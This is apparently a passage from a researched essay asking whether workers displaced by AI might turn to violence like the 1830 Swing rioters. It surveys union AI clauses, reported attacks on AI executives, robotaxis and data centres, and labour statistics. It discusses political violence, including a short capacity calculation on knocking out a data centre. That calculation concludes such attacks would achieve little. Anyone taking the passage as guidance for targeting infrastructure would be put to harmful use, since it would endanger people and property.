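Surveys of "sabotage" tend to obscure these differences. In 2025 Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, reported that 31 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The category included refusing to use AI tools or take AI training, tampering with performance figures, and deliberately producing poor work. Some of these employees had only declined to use a product, so the headline figure is misleading if it is read as a measure of Luddite-style resistance. Writer also has a commercial interest in persuading managers that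 they need help introducing AI.

A better survey would ask about each act separately, why the person did it, and whether the tool did part of their job. Quiet refusal is a plausible form of resistance, but without such a survey nobody knows how common it is.

### Why creative unions are more visible

Union membership is the most obvious difference between Hollywood and the average office. Axios reports that unions represented 11.2 per cent of American workers in 2025, but only 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance. Most clerical workers therefore have no union contract that could include an AI clause, and no union to call a strike. Tim Newman of TechEquity, a campaign group, says that high pay and perks gave white-collar technology workers an "illusion of protection" that kept them from organising.

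AI clauses have spread with little publicity in the contracts of unionized office and media workers. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists and is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* describes a structure for handling new AI tools at Frontier Communications, a telephone company in California. Verizon workers won hiring guarantees in 2026 without striking again, which their union credits to their seven-week strike ten years earlier.

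Actors also have more power to stop production. A studio cannot easily replace the lead halfway through a film, whereas a company whose call-center agents walk out may be able to send their calls to a contractor. The actor's complaint is easier to explain to the public, because people understand at once why someone would object to a studio copying her face. A clerk whose department has stopped replacing people who leave may not even know that AI was the reason.

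The people who have lost most to AI are less visible in the fight over it than some who have lost less. Freelance translators and illustrators have stronger evidence of lost work than screen actors do, but they have fewer ways to penalize a client for replacing them. In the United States, competition law treats them as separate businesses, which makes it risky for them to agree on rates together.

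### What the limits achieved, and what they cost

Collective bargaining has stopped a few uses of AI, at Politico for example, but more often it has made companies pay for them. Game companies pay for generated lines, and advertisers pay higher session fees for a synthetic performer than for a human at union rates. In film and television, the requirement to bargain over synthetic performers mainly adds delay and risk.

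None of this shows that the contracts saved many jobs. The studios had hardly begun to use synthetic performers when they agreed to limit them, so there was little displacement to prevent. Screenwriters lost work despite their 2023 clauses, and the guild attributes the loss to the whole industry shrinking. A better test would compare union productions with similar non-union ones over several years, and count both the people they hired and the tasks they gave to AI. Rules on staffing may matter more than rules on AI. The writers' contract requires some series to employ two writers during production besides the showrunner, and a studio has to fill those posts whatever its software can do.

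Employers argue that such limits can hurt the workers they are meant to protect. Studios dislike writing rules for a technology before they know how they will use it. Call centre companies and their suppliers make similar arguments against the Senate bill. One critic in Smart Customer Service's *Bill Seeks to Protect Americans' Access to U.S.-Based Customer Service* warns that discouraging innovation would harm customers and job security. Baker Johnson of UJET, which sells call centre software, blames poor service on outdated systems that do not work together, whether the agent is a person or an AI.

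These critics have an interest in selling the technology, but they have a point about quality. The AI assistant described earlier made support agents faster, especially beginners. A rule against the assistant would leave customers waiting longer and new staff with less help. But automation can also make the remaining work worse. In *Angry callers, complex calls*, Isaacs (2026) describes customers who are furious by the time they reach a person, because a website and a chatbot have both failed them first.

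Whether a limit reduces employment depends largely on demand. If the number of calls is fixed, keeping such a tool out protects jobs at the customer's expense. If demand is elastic enough (*e* = 1.5 in the earlier formula) and the company passes on the saving, a tool that makes agents 15 per cent faster would increase the work for them by about 7 per cent, so the limit would reduce employment. The employers' argument is therefore weakest for call centres, because customers do not ring more often when their calls become cheaper to answer.

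It is also weak where the software needs no human operator. A cheap synthetic actor creates no work for the actor it replaces, however many films the studio makes. It could still help other people if the saving allowed the studio to make a film that would otherwise never have been made, and a producer could argue this under the "significant additional value" clause.

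## Who has attacked AI's people and property, and why

Physical attacks on AI companies and the people connected with them have been rare, and the most serious happened in 2026. The targets include driverless taxis, a power substation, and the homes of an AI executive and a city councillor. News searches found no attack between 2024 and 2026 by a worker who said AI had taken their work. The few attackers whose motives are reasonably clear acted for other reasons, such as fear that AI would wipe out humanity.

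### The attacks at Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) describes a document police found on him that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction".

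He had apparently been writing about this for months. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man", one of six essays published under his name online that year. The essay compares advanced AI to a stronger civilisation that conquers a weaker one, and it praises people who would die or kill for their ideas. He had also posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI says he had no other part in the group, and it condemned the attack. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), a co-founder of another protest group, Stop AI, recalls that the attacker asked on its forum whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. Moderators replied that this would get him banned, and he never returned.

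His lawyer blames the attack on mental illness. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), she calls the case "a property crime at best", and she has since said he was suffering from acute psychosis. A fear of extinction could still have been his motive, since a person in psychosis can take the content of his fears from things he has read.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. In July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but the defence was not asking for it at that stage, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.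 *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were trying to identify a young woman who had telephoned his hotel on his behalf and who they thought might have helped him.

The firebombing fails both parts of the test. Its target was a house, not a machine that does someone's work, and nobody has identified a job that Moreno-Gama lost to AI. He wrote instead about the survival of the human species.

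Two days later, two people in their twenties allegedly fired at the same house from a car. Police arrested them, but *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had meant to target Altman. Without a known motive, there is no good reason to count the shooting as an attack on AI.

*From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), a RealClearMarkets opinion article that draws on reporting by The Atlantic, recounts that a Stop AI co-founder allegedly assaulted another leader of the group in November 2025 after giving up on non-violence. Callers told police that he had threatened to kill OpenAI employees. The company locked down its San Francisco offices, and he then disappeared.

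### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis do work that people are paid to do, so they fit the test on target better than anything else attacked in these years. But nobody has shown that the people who burned the taxis drove for a living or were acting for people who did.

On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty car belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. The car had been at the front of a small traffic jam when someone jumped on its bonnet. People broke its windows and set it on fire with fireworks. Firefighters heard that about ten people took part, according to Fortune (2024). TechSpot (2024) found no clear motive.

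Some residents disliked the cars. A vehicle run by Waymo's rival Cruise had been in an accident with a pedestrian, and activists had been stopping driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. But Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won’t help build a better future* calls it "too convenient" to treat the fire as a public backlash against an unwanted technology. The combination of a crowd with fireworks and an empty, stationary car is enough to explain much of what happened.

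In June 2025 people burned at least five Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against federal immigration raids. *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* (Ticong, 2025) reports that demonstrators appeared to single out the driverless cars, and that Waymo suspended service in the affected areas. Time quoted California's governor, Gavin Newsom, blaming "insurgent groups" and "anarchists". Even if the crowd chose the cars deliberately, the protest was about immigration. People may have picked the cars because they belonged to a large company or because there was no driver to hurt, and neither reason has much to do with taxi drivers' work.

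New York drivers who did face losing work to these cars resisted through their union, and nobody damaged a car. In HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*, Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, describes how the 28,000-member union of taxi and ride-hailing drivers kept up the pressure until the state withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis and the city let a testing permit lapse. This was targeted resistance by both parts of the test.

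### Data centres and the officials who approve them

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. A note under the doormat read "No data centers". A week later police had named no suspect and given no motive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Lundberg points out that the note is too short to show whether the gunman was angry about his electricity bill or had some broader conviction. Whatever the motive, the shooting fails the test on target, because the gunman attacked a home and not a technology that does someone's job.

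The motive behind an attack in Arizona is even less clear. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reports that a 23-year-old man allegedly set off an explosive device at a substation in June 2026 and was badly burned. The only known connection with AI is that the substation supplies a nearby data centre. The electricity company confirmed that the man was not an employee, and prosecutors have announced no motive.

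In July 2026, activists in the Netherlands from the environmental group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre. They cited its electricity use and the undemocratic power of the very rich, according to *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), an analysis by The Soufan Center, an American research group that studies political violence. The analysis also mentions a disrupted plot to kill senior officials at a White House event in June. The plotters had a range of grievances, including the water that data centres consume.

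Lawful opposition to data centres is far larger than violent opposition. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, according to a Gallup poll. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites a count of hundreds of local opposition groups in 42 states by the end of 2025. New York has imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres. After the council of a town of 12,000 people near St Louis approved a data centre, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. In July 2026 the Soufan Center reported that Michigan was trying to pass a ban like New York's, and that people had protested in both Republican and Democratic states.

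Most of this opposition has little to do with lost tasks. The Soufan Center collected a year of posts about data centres, mainly from X and Reddit, and found that the dominant complaints were strain on the electricity supply and the use or pollution of water. People complained about land less steadily, usually when a particular case made the news. One family in Georgia faced the forced sale of their home to make way for a power line that would send only 20 to 30 per cent of its electricity to residential areas.

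The grievances differ in what would settle them. Moving a data centre to another state would satisfy a resident worried about her well or her electricity bill, but it would not help a translator, because the same software would go on translating from the new building. The resident would have much the same complaint if the data centre stored photographs instead of running AI.

The Soufan Center found in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in online discussion of the subject. Its later analysis puts jobs among the broader worries about AI, behind power and water. Neither analysis gives the share of posts on each theme, so it is hard to say whether job fears faded or other complaints grew. People who write such posts mostly fear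 losing work in future, whereas the threshers had already lost theirs.

### Attacks by workers

The closest case to modern machine-breaking is from 2020, when police in Tempe, Arizona, arrested a man on suspicion of deliberately crashing his car into a Waymo van with self-driving equipment. KNAU, a local radio station, reported that Waymo called him a disgruntled former driver and said he had done something similar the year before. Attacking the van resembles machine-breaking if the van was meant to replace drivers like him. But drivers fall out with employers for many reasons, and Waymo did not mention automation in describing him.

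Workers still attack their employers' property. In April 2026 a fire destroyed a warehouse in Ontario, California, and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Federal prosecutors charged a man who had worked there for three weeks, according to Ohio Employer Law Blog's *When workplace frustration becomes a five-alarm fire* (2026). ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, quotes messages he allegedly sent, including "All you had to do was pay us enough to live." His complaint was about wages and shareholders, and none of the quoted messages mentions AI or robots.

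The table below lists the main incidents from 2024 to 2026 that involved AI's people or property, including one threat that led to a terrorism charge. None of the accused has a known link to a job that AI took over.

| Incident | Stated or alleged motive | Legal outcome so far | Target and motive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car burned, San Francisco, February 2024 | None clear | Unclear | Target could fit; motive unknown |
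| Threat to burn an xAI facility, Tennessee, February 2025 | Anger at Elon Musk and Donald Trump | One man charged with an act of terrorism | Fails on motive |
| Waymo cars burned, Los Angeles, June 2025 | Unclear; set during protests against immigration raids | Unclear | Target could fit; motive probably fails |
| Repeated damage to Waymo cars, San Francisco, 2025 | None known | One man charged with four counts of vandalism | Target could fit; motive unknown |
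| Shots at a councillor's home, Indianapolis, April 2026 | Opposition to data centres | No suspect named by mid-April | Fails on target |
| Firebomb at Altman's home, April 2026 | Fear of human extinction | Not guilty plea; preliminary hearing set for August | Fails on both |
| Shots near Altman's home, April 2026 | Unclear | Two people arrested | Fails on target |
| Explosion at a substation, Arizona, June 2026 | None stated | One man indicted; trial tentatively set for March 2027 | Motive unknown |
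| Balloons thrown at a Microsoft data centre, Netherlands, July 2026 | Electricity use and the power of the very rich | Unclear | Fails on motive |

These incidents are weak evidence about what displaced workers might do, because only the xAI threat, the firebombing and the Dutch protest have a reasonably clear motive. If displaced workers were behind 30 per cent of all such incidents, three picked at random would still include none of theirs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Reporters also have little reason to find out the former job of someone accused of slashing tyres, and an employee who quietly damages a tool at work may never make the news. There has almost certainly been no wave of attacks by displaced workers, but there may have been isolated ones.

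### Measuring the threat

No official body seems to have published a count of attacks on AI's people and property. The closest count is from the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University, which by April 2026 had recorded at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. This count is a minimum because officials do not report every threat, and it excludes companies and their staff.

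The Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts in its year of data, a small fraction of all posts against data centres. Most direct threats were against buildings and equipment. Threats came in bursts after news stories, and many were jokes, memes or vague talk of burning "a data center". Soufan analyst Clara Broekaert told Heatmap News, in an interview quoted by the Miami Herald, that threats had risen sharply since early 2024 and increasingly named the officials who approve projects.

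The number of posts is a poor guide to violence, because one angry person can write fifty and a person planning an attack may write none. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says the true scale and intent of such threats are among the hardest things for counterterrorism officials to establish.

After the health insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in December 2024, 41 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 told Emerson College that the killing was at least somewhat acceptable. Supporters of the attack on Altman compared it to Thompson's killing online, though the Soufan Center found far fewer of them than supporters of that killing. The poll suggests that many young people would excuse violence against an unpopular executive, but it asked about a health insurer, and approving of a crime does not mean being willing to commit one.

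### Comparisons with the industrial era

Lundberg makes the fullest case that the attacks follow an industrial-era pattern. He argues that violence over displacement begins with local, disorganised acts against a specific target, and becomes more dangerous if a movement later takes up the grievance. He compares the Indianapolis shooting to Luddite attacks because it involved one official, one project and one demand.

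That resemblance is only in form. The Luddites Lundberg has in mind broke machines that undercut their own trade, but nobody knows whether the Indianapolis gunman had a trade at risk. Lundberg also accepts that Altman's attacker had no known personal stake, and groups him with the rare people who believe a technology threatens humanity. So by his own account, neither of the best-known attacks of April 2026 has been shown to be violence over job loss. His argument is stronger as a warning about what might happen if office workers lose their jobs and have no union to turn to.

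Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, compares the present with the late nineteenth century, when technology also changed faster than institutions could adapt. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he saw the parallel even though the firebombing was "most likely" the act of a disturbed individual. Both views can hold if he means that rapid change makes people anxious in general, but that is a much weaker claim than that people attack AI because it has taken their work.

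Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter on hostility to AI, told Dawn that talk of extinction, not AI's effects on jobs or the environment, had radicalised Moreno-Gama. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, accused "doomers" of helping to incite the firebombing. People replied that AI executives have themselves warned of disaster and mass unemployment. The evidence supports Weiss-Blatt's account of what Moreno-Gama feared, but it cannot show that he would have been harmless without those fears.

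Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objects to calling such attackers lone wolves, because they belong to online communities even when they act alone. He links the attacks on AI figures to the vandalism of Tesla cars and showrooms in 2025, which was a response to Musk's work for the Trump administration. He divides hostility to technology into fear for livelihoods, fear for social ties and nature, and fear for human existence. The threshers feared for their livelihoods, while Moreno-Gama feared for human existence. Studies that group all three kinds as "anti-technology" violence can therefore show a rising trend without showing that any of it comes from lost work.

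### The response so far

Prosecutors have treated the most serious cases as terrorism or something close to it. The US Attorney in San Francisco promised to treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism. In Tennessee, the man accused of threatening xAI, Musk's AI company, faces a terrorism charge although he burned nothing (Associated Press, 2025). San Francisco's district attorney has also been strict about damage to driverless cars, and her office asked the court to keep a man accused of vandalising Waymo vehicles in custody until his trial (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In an earlier case, described by Futurism, a person accused of slashing Waymo tyres was held without bail.

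Technology companies are buying more protection. Rory Moran, who runs executive security at a private firm, told Dawn that demand had clearly risen in recent months, though he has an interest in saying so.

Some governments have responded to the complaints as well as the crimes. Besides the moratorium in New York, a bill in Congress would require states to consider making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, so that households do not. This could ease anger over electricity bills, but it would not help freelance illustrators who have lost clients to AI.

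Federal agencies have begun to circulate warnings about "anti-technology extremists", according to a WIRED report that the conservative magazine The New American relays in *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*. The magazine objects that the label is so broad it could cover peaceful protesters and ordinary critics of AI. The magazine is partisan, but its concern is reasonable. The New York drivers opposed driverless taxis as firmly as anyone, and a definition based on hostility to a technology would not easily distinguish them from someone who burned one. Lundberg's argument suggests that grouping them together would be a serious mistake, since he credits organisations like theirs with keeping such disputes peaceful.

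## Whether the conditions of 1830 hold for workers displaced by AI

People who cite the Swing Riots as a warning about AI usually leave part of their argument unstated. In full, it runs like this:

1. Automating a single task, threshing, helped to cause violence in 1830.
2. It did so under particular conditions, such as a lack of other work and a machine within easy reach.
3. AI is now taking over single tasks from clerical and creative workers.
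4. The same conditions hold again.
5. Displaced workers are therefore likely to attack AI.

There is good evidence that threshing machines helped cause the riots and that AI now takes over single tasks. The evidence on the conditions of 1830 is more mixed. The remaining questions are whether those conditions hold today and whether violence would be likely even if they did.

### How much one precedent can support

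Violence was the exception even in 1830, since nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no recorded Swing incident of any kind. The precedent supports the claim that such conditions make violence more likely and that unrest in a minority of places can add up to a national wave, but it is not a reason to expect violence from a typical group of displaced workers.

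Choosing 1830 as the precedent also biases the argument toward expecting unrest, because people remember 1830 for its violence. Telephone operators and secretaries lost work to machines without rioting. Caprettini and Voth mention both groups and write that unrest over technological unemployment "has so far been a rare event". They give two reasons why recent cases differ from threshing: the losses came gradually and affected a small part of the workforce, and new technology often created skilled jobs, which the threshing machine did not.

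### Finding other work

Labourers in 1830 had few other jobs to go to in winter, especially far from a manufacturing town. Displaced office workers today have better prospects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because of closures, lack of work or abolished positions. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent had found new work. The share was slightly higher, at 69.2 per cent, among people who had lost sales and office jobs.

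Displaced workers' new jobs often pay less than their old ones. Among people who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the survey two years earlier. If people who lost full-time jobs were as likely to find work as other displaced workers, only about 27 per cent of them had found another full-time job that paid at least as much.

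Professional workers have also had more trouble finding work. This group includes translators, illustrators and software developers, along with nurses and teachers. In January 2026, 20.4 per cent of those displaced from professional jobs were unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024) puts the share two years earlier at 9.4 per cent. The figures cover job losses from every cause, so they do not show that AI was responsible.

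They also leave out graduates who cannot find a first job, since they have no lost job to report.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored occupations on how well their workers would be able to cope if AI took their jobs, based on the workers' savings, age and transferable skills and the population density of their areas. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million had an above-average ability to adapt, and 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter. Most of those 6.1 million do clerical work, as office clerks, secretaries or receptionists, and about 86 per cent are women.

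The scores come mainly from studies of local job losses, after which displaced workers could apply for similar jobs elsewhere. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the scores would be less reliable if AI took work from several related occupations at once. For example, being able to do payroll work would be of little help to a displaced secretary if firms were cutting payroll clerks too.

### Support for people who lose work

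Most American states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, usually at about half the worker's former wage, with a cap. This period is longer than the threshing season, but a thresher could expect farm work again in spring. A translator whose clients have switched to software may still have no work when the payments stop.

Freelancers generally cannot claim regular unemployment insurance, because it is for people with recent wages from an employer. Congress extended help to the self-employed during the pandemic, but the programme ended in 2021. New graduates without enough past earnings cannot claim either. Support is therefore weakest for freelancers and young people looking for their first job, two groups for whom there is evidence of harm from AI. It is uncertain how much this raises the risk of violence, because the evidence that more generous poor relief prevented riots in 1830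 is weak.

Money may also fail to remove the grievance. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most would give up their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of their pay. A third valued their work mainly for its own sake, and 26 per cent mainly for pay and benefits. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey and employs Jacobs.

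Illustrators may be in that third more often than threshers were, though labourers also minded losing more than their wages. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs would also leave for less money, by two to four percentage points of their salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. They seem more resigned to losing their jobs than determined to fight, though Jacobs cannot tell whether the sense of threat or the willingness to leave came first.

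### Votes, unions and courts

Most displaced workers in rich democracies can vote, which almost no farm labourer could do in 1830. Politicians also have a reason to court them. Wooldridge (2026) notes in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* that Bernie Sanders on the left and Josh Hawley on the right often sound interchangeable on AI. He also reports that local opponents blocked or stalled 48 American data centre projects in 2025, worth $156 billion in total.

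Those victories help residents more than displaced workers. Workers can make themselves heard most directly through a union or a court case, but few office workers have a union, and copyright suits do not help a clerk, or an illustrator whose clients prefer a cheaper picture.

Having a vote may not be enough if people think nobody listens. The Soufan Center found anti-AI posts expressing frustration with decisions that users saw as undemocratic and institutions they saw as indifferent. In The National (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who researches anti-technology extremism, says that people harmed by progress have a right to help shape it, and that listening to them could reduce extremism. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, defends New York's pause on data centres for the same reason and rejects the idea that regulation rewards extremists.

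The authorities could also close off legal protest by treating it as a threat. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) makes this argument from the socialist left, as The New American did from the right.

In 1830, riots spread more easily into parishes that petitioned, which complicates the idea that legal protest keeps people peaceful. Legal protest may both offer an alternative to violence and build networks that rioters could use.

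### How concentrated the losses are

The threshers' losses fell on neighbours with the same employer, and were also large relative to the local economy. In the average parish in Caprettini and Voth's data, 38.6 per cent of workers were in agriculture. If threshing made up half their winter work, and a machine removed four-fifths of it, a fully mechanised parish lost

0.386 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15

or about 15 per cent of its winter work. This is a rough upper figure, because Caprettini and Voth's occupations come from 1801 and many farms kept the flail.

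The clerical jobs that worry Manning and colleagues are less geographically concentrated. Workers in highly exposed occupations with poor prospects make up 3.9 per cent of American employment on average, and between 2.4 and 6.9 per cent in individual metropolitan areas. The highest shares are in smaller places, including the college town of Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois. If AI eliminated every one of these jobs in the worst-affected area, the loss would be less than half the thresher's 15 per cent. But all highly exposed occupations together employ about a quarter of the workforce, so wider displacement could exceed that share.

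The losses have also been slow. The Daily Herald reports that the number of American customer service representatives fell by 4.8 per cent in the year to May 2025. At that rate, half the jobs would disappear in about 14 years, and much of the reduction could come from people leaving for other reasons. The sudden closure of a large call centre in a small town would be much closer to the conditions of 1830 than this gradual national decline is.

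Freelancers can lose work faster, but they are spread across thousands of clients, and a translator in Leeds may never meet one in Lyon who shares the same grievance. They can find each other online more easily than labourers in distant counties could in 1830, and the Soufan Center has observed that complaints about existing data centres prompted opposition in places that did not yet have one. Online contact spreads grievances well but is less effective at gathering a crowd outside one building.

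Nothing yet resembles the shared shocks of 1830, when poor harvests coincided with a political crisis. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) quotes a prediction of a "real populist backlash" if unemployment moves by two percentage points and people believe AI is the cause. The prediction is plausible, but a political backlash could be entirely peaceful.

### Whether software offers a target

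Breaking a farm's only threshing machine gave the threshers their work back. A translator displaced by AI cannot get her work back by smashing a client's laptop, because the software runs on distant computers and the client can reach it from another device. If someone destroyed one of those computers, the AI company could run another copy elsewhere.

Attacking a whole data centre need not change this. Suppose a service runs on *k* equal sites, and has a fraction *r* more capacity than its customers need. After the loss of one site, the remaining capacity, as a multiple of what customers need, is

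(1 + *r*)(1 − 1/*k*)

In an invented example, an AI service that lost one of ten equal sites, and had 15 per cent spare capacity beforehand, would still have 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 times the capacity it needed, so it could handle every request. With no spare capacity, it would have only 0.9 times what it needed, but the shortage would be spread over all its customers until the company repaired the site or rented another. A service that relied on a single site would be easier to stop, but its customers could still use a competitor or a model they had downloaded to their own machines.

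Attackers would also have less to gain than in 1830. If a farmer replaced eight of his ten threshers with a machine, breaking it could give all eight their jobs back. An arsonist who disabled a translation service for a week would share any extra work with translators around the world but face the whole punishment himself. This is the clearest difference between threshing machines and most office software, and it greatly weakens the motive to break machines to recover work.

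Displaced workers could attack a data centre to force a concession, as the miners around Long Benton did when they wrecked colliery machinery, or to punish a company. To win a concession, they would have to demand something that somebody could grant, and an AI supplier cannot easily order its thousands of customers to rehire their translators.

People may also target whoever or whatever they can reach. Veilleux-Lepage, as summarised by the Soufan Center, argues that AI creates an "accountability gap" because no single person clearly made the decision that caused a harm. He expects anger to shift to people with little protection, such as local officials, as executives hire more guards. The threats against officials over data centres fit this prediction. In 1830, crowds with no threshing machines nearby similarly attacked workhouses or expelled an overseer.

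Data centres may be becoming a symbol of AI in general. Axios cites a Pew Research Center poll in which living near a data centre made little difference to people's views of data centres. This suggests opponents are not reacting only to local noise or water use. A displaced worker could therefore target a data centre as a symbol, even though destroying it would not bring back any work.

Driverless taxis are the exception, because attacks on them could bring back some work. Burning one removes only one car from a fleet, but repeated attacks might persuade a company to withdraw from a district, which would give human drivers more passengers. Targeted resistance is therefore more likely from drivers than from clerks and illustrators, who compete with software they cannot physically attack.

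### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Farm labourers in 1830 | Workers displaced by AI | Does it hold again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated income loss | Large losses for men in the same village | Large for some freelancers, but scattered; slower for office and call centre staff | Partly |
| No exit | Little other winter work far from towns | About two-thirds of displaced Americans find work, often for less pay; beginners struggle | Mostly no |
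| Weak support | Poor relief, often meagre and humiliating | Insurance for employees, little for freelancers or first-time jobseekers | For some |
| No legal voice | Almost no votes and no lasting unions | Votes and courts, but few unions and little control over lost tasks | Mostly no |
| A reachable target | A few machines nearby that a crowd could break | Vehicles and data centres are reachable; the software is not | No for most office work |
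| A shared trigger | Poor harvests, political crisis and nearby riots | No comparable shock by late 2026 | Not yet |

The evidence from 1830 is strongest for two conditions, concentrated income loss and the spread of riots from neighbouring places. Neither fully holds today. The conditions are connected, so they could change together. If unemployment rose quickly, it would make other jobs scarcer, strain public support and provide a trigger within a few months.

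### Automation and voting

More recent evidence of how people respond to automation comes from research on industrial robots. In 2018 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American labour markets by their exposure to robots, and found more support for Donald Trump in 2016 where exposure was higher. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. This assumes that nothing else about the election would have changed, so the estimate is less reliable than the association between robot exposure and support for Trump.

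Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Robots may already have pushed a voter into a different job, so his current job is a poor measure of his exposure to them. The researchers instead estimated which jobs a person with his characteristics would probably have held before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast his country was adopting robots. Support for the radical right was higher among more exposed voters.

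Both studies concern factory machinery, and clerical workers might vote differently. But the studies suggest that people who lose from automation often express their anger through elections, and that they are not necessarily angry at the machines. Jacobs reviews research linking exposure to automation with hostility towards outsiders and support for parties that often do not favour larger welfare payments. Workers who blame immigrants for losses that robots caused have little reason to attack the robots.

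Jacobs's own survey found that workers who valued their jobs mainly for pay took the most negative view of AI's political effects. But workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were also more pessimistic about politics and more likely to believe the system is "rigged", and this link was strongest among those who valued purpose, community or status. These are associations, so people who already distrusted politics may have expected worse from AI. Still, they suggest that income support would leave some political anger in place.

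### Fear and willingness to act

Many Americans fear AI's effect on work. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Wooldridge cites a poll in which 40 per cent feared losing their own jobs to technology, up from 28 per cent two years earlier. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported majorities for both views.

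The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent four months earlier, while their overall views of AI hardly changed. Among people under 30, 70 per cent were opposed. Young adults also have strong fears about jobs, but nobody has shown that these fears cause their opposition to data centres, the most visible part of the AI industry.

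Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may not approve of violence, and those who approve may not take part. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) asked 1,115 American citizens whether politicians were ever justified in calling for violence against their political enemies. Five per cent said they sometimes were, and 84 per cent said never. This is little evidence of attitudes to attacks on AI, since a person could reject such calls from politicians and still excuse an attack on an empty building. No survey or experiment seems to have asked workers who lost tasks to AI whether they would support or join an attack on it.

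Behaviour so far gives a rough upper limit. When none of *n* people has done something, statisticians often take 3/*n* as the highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million displaced Americans from 2023 to 2025, including those who had held their jobs for less than three years. Suppose that AI displaced 5 per cent of them, or 370,000 people, and that none attacked AI's people or property. The true rate could still be as high as

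3 ÷ 370,000 ≈ 1 in 123,000

If AI later displaced ten million people, that rate would mean about 80 attacks. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and reporters may have missed an attacker's former job. The formula is also valid only if people act independently, but riots in 1830 set off others nearby, so a long quiet period did not reliably predict a quiet month afterwards.

### The case for expecting violence

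The best argument for expecting violence starts with how fast AI is spreading. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, whereas Wooldridge notes that many ordinary Americans waited four decades for electricity. Laws, unions and retraining schemes change slowly, and if AI improves faster than they do, many people could lose work before anyone has arranged other support. Wooldridge expects rebellions on an unprecedented scale unless governments handle the change well, and thinks a new type of terrorism is possible.

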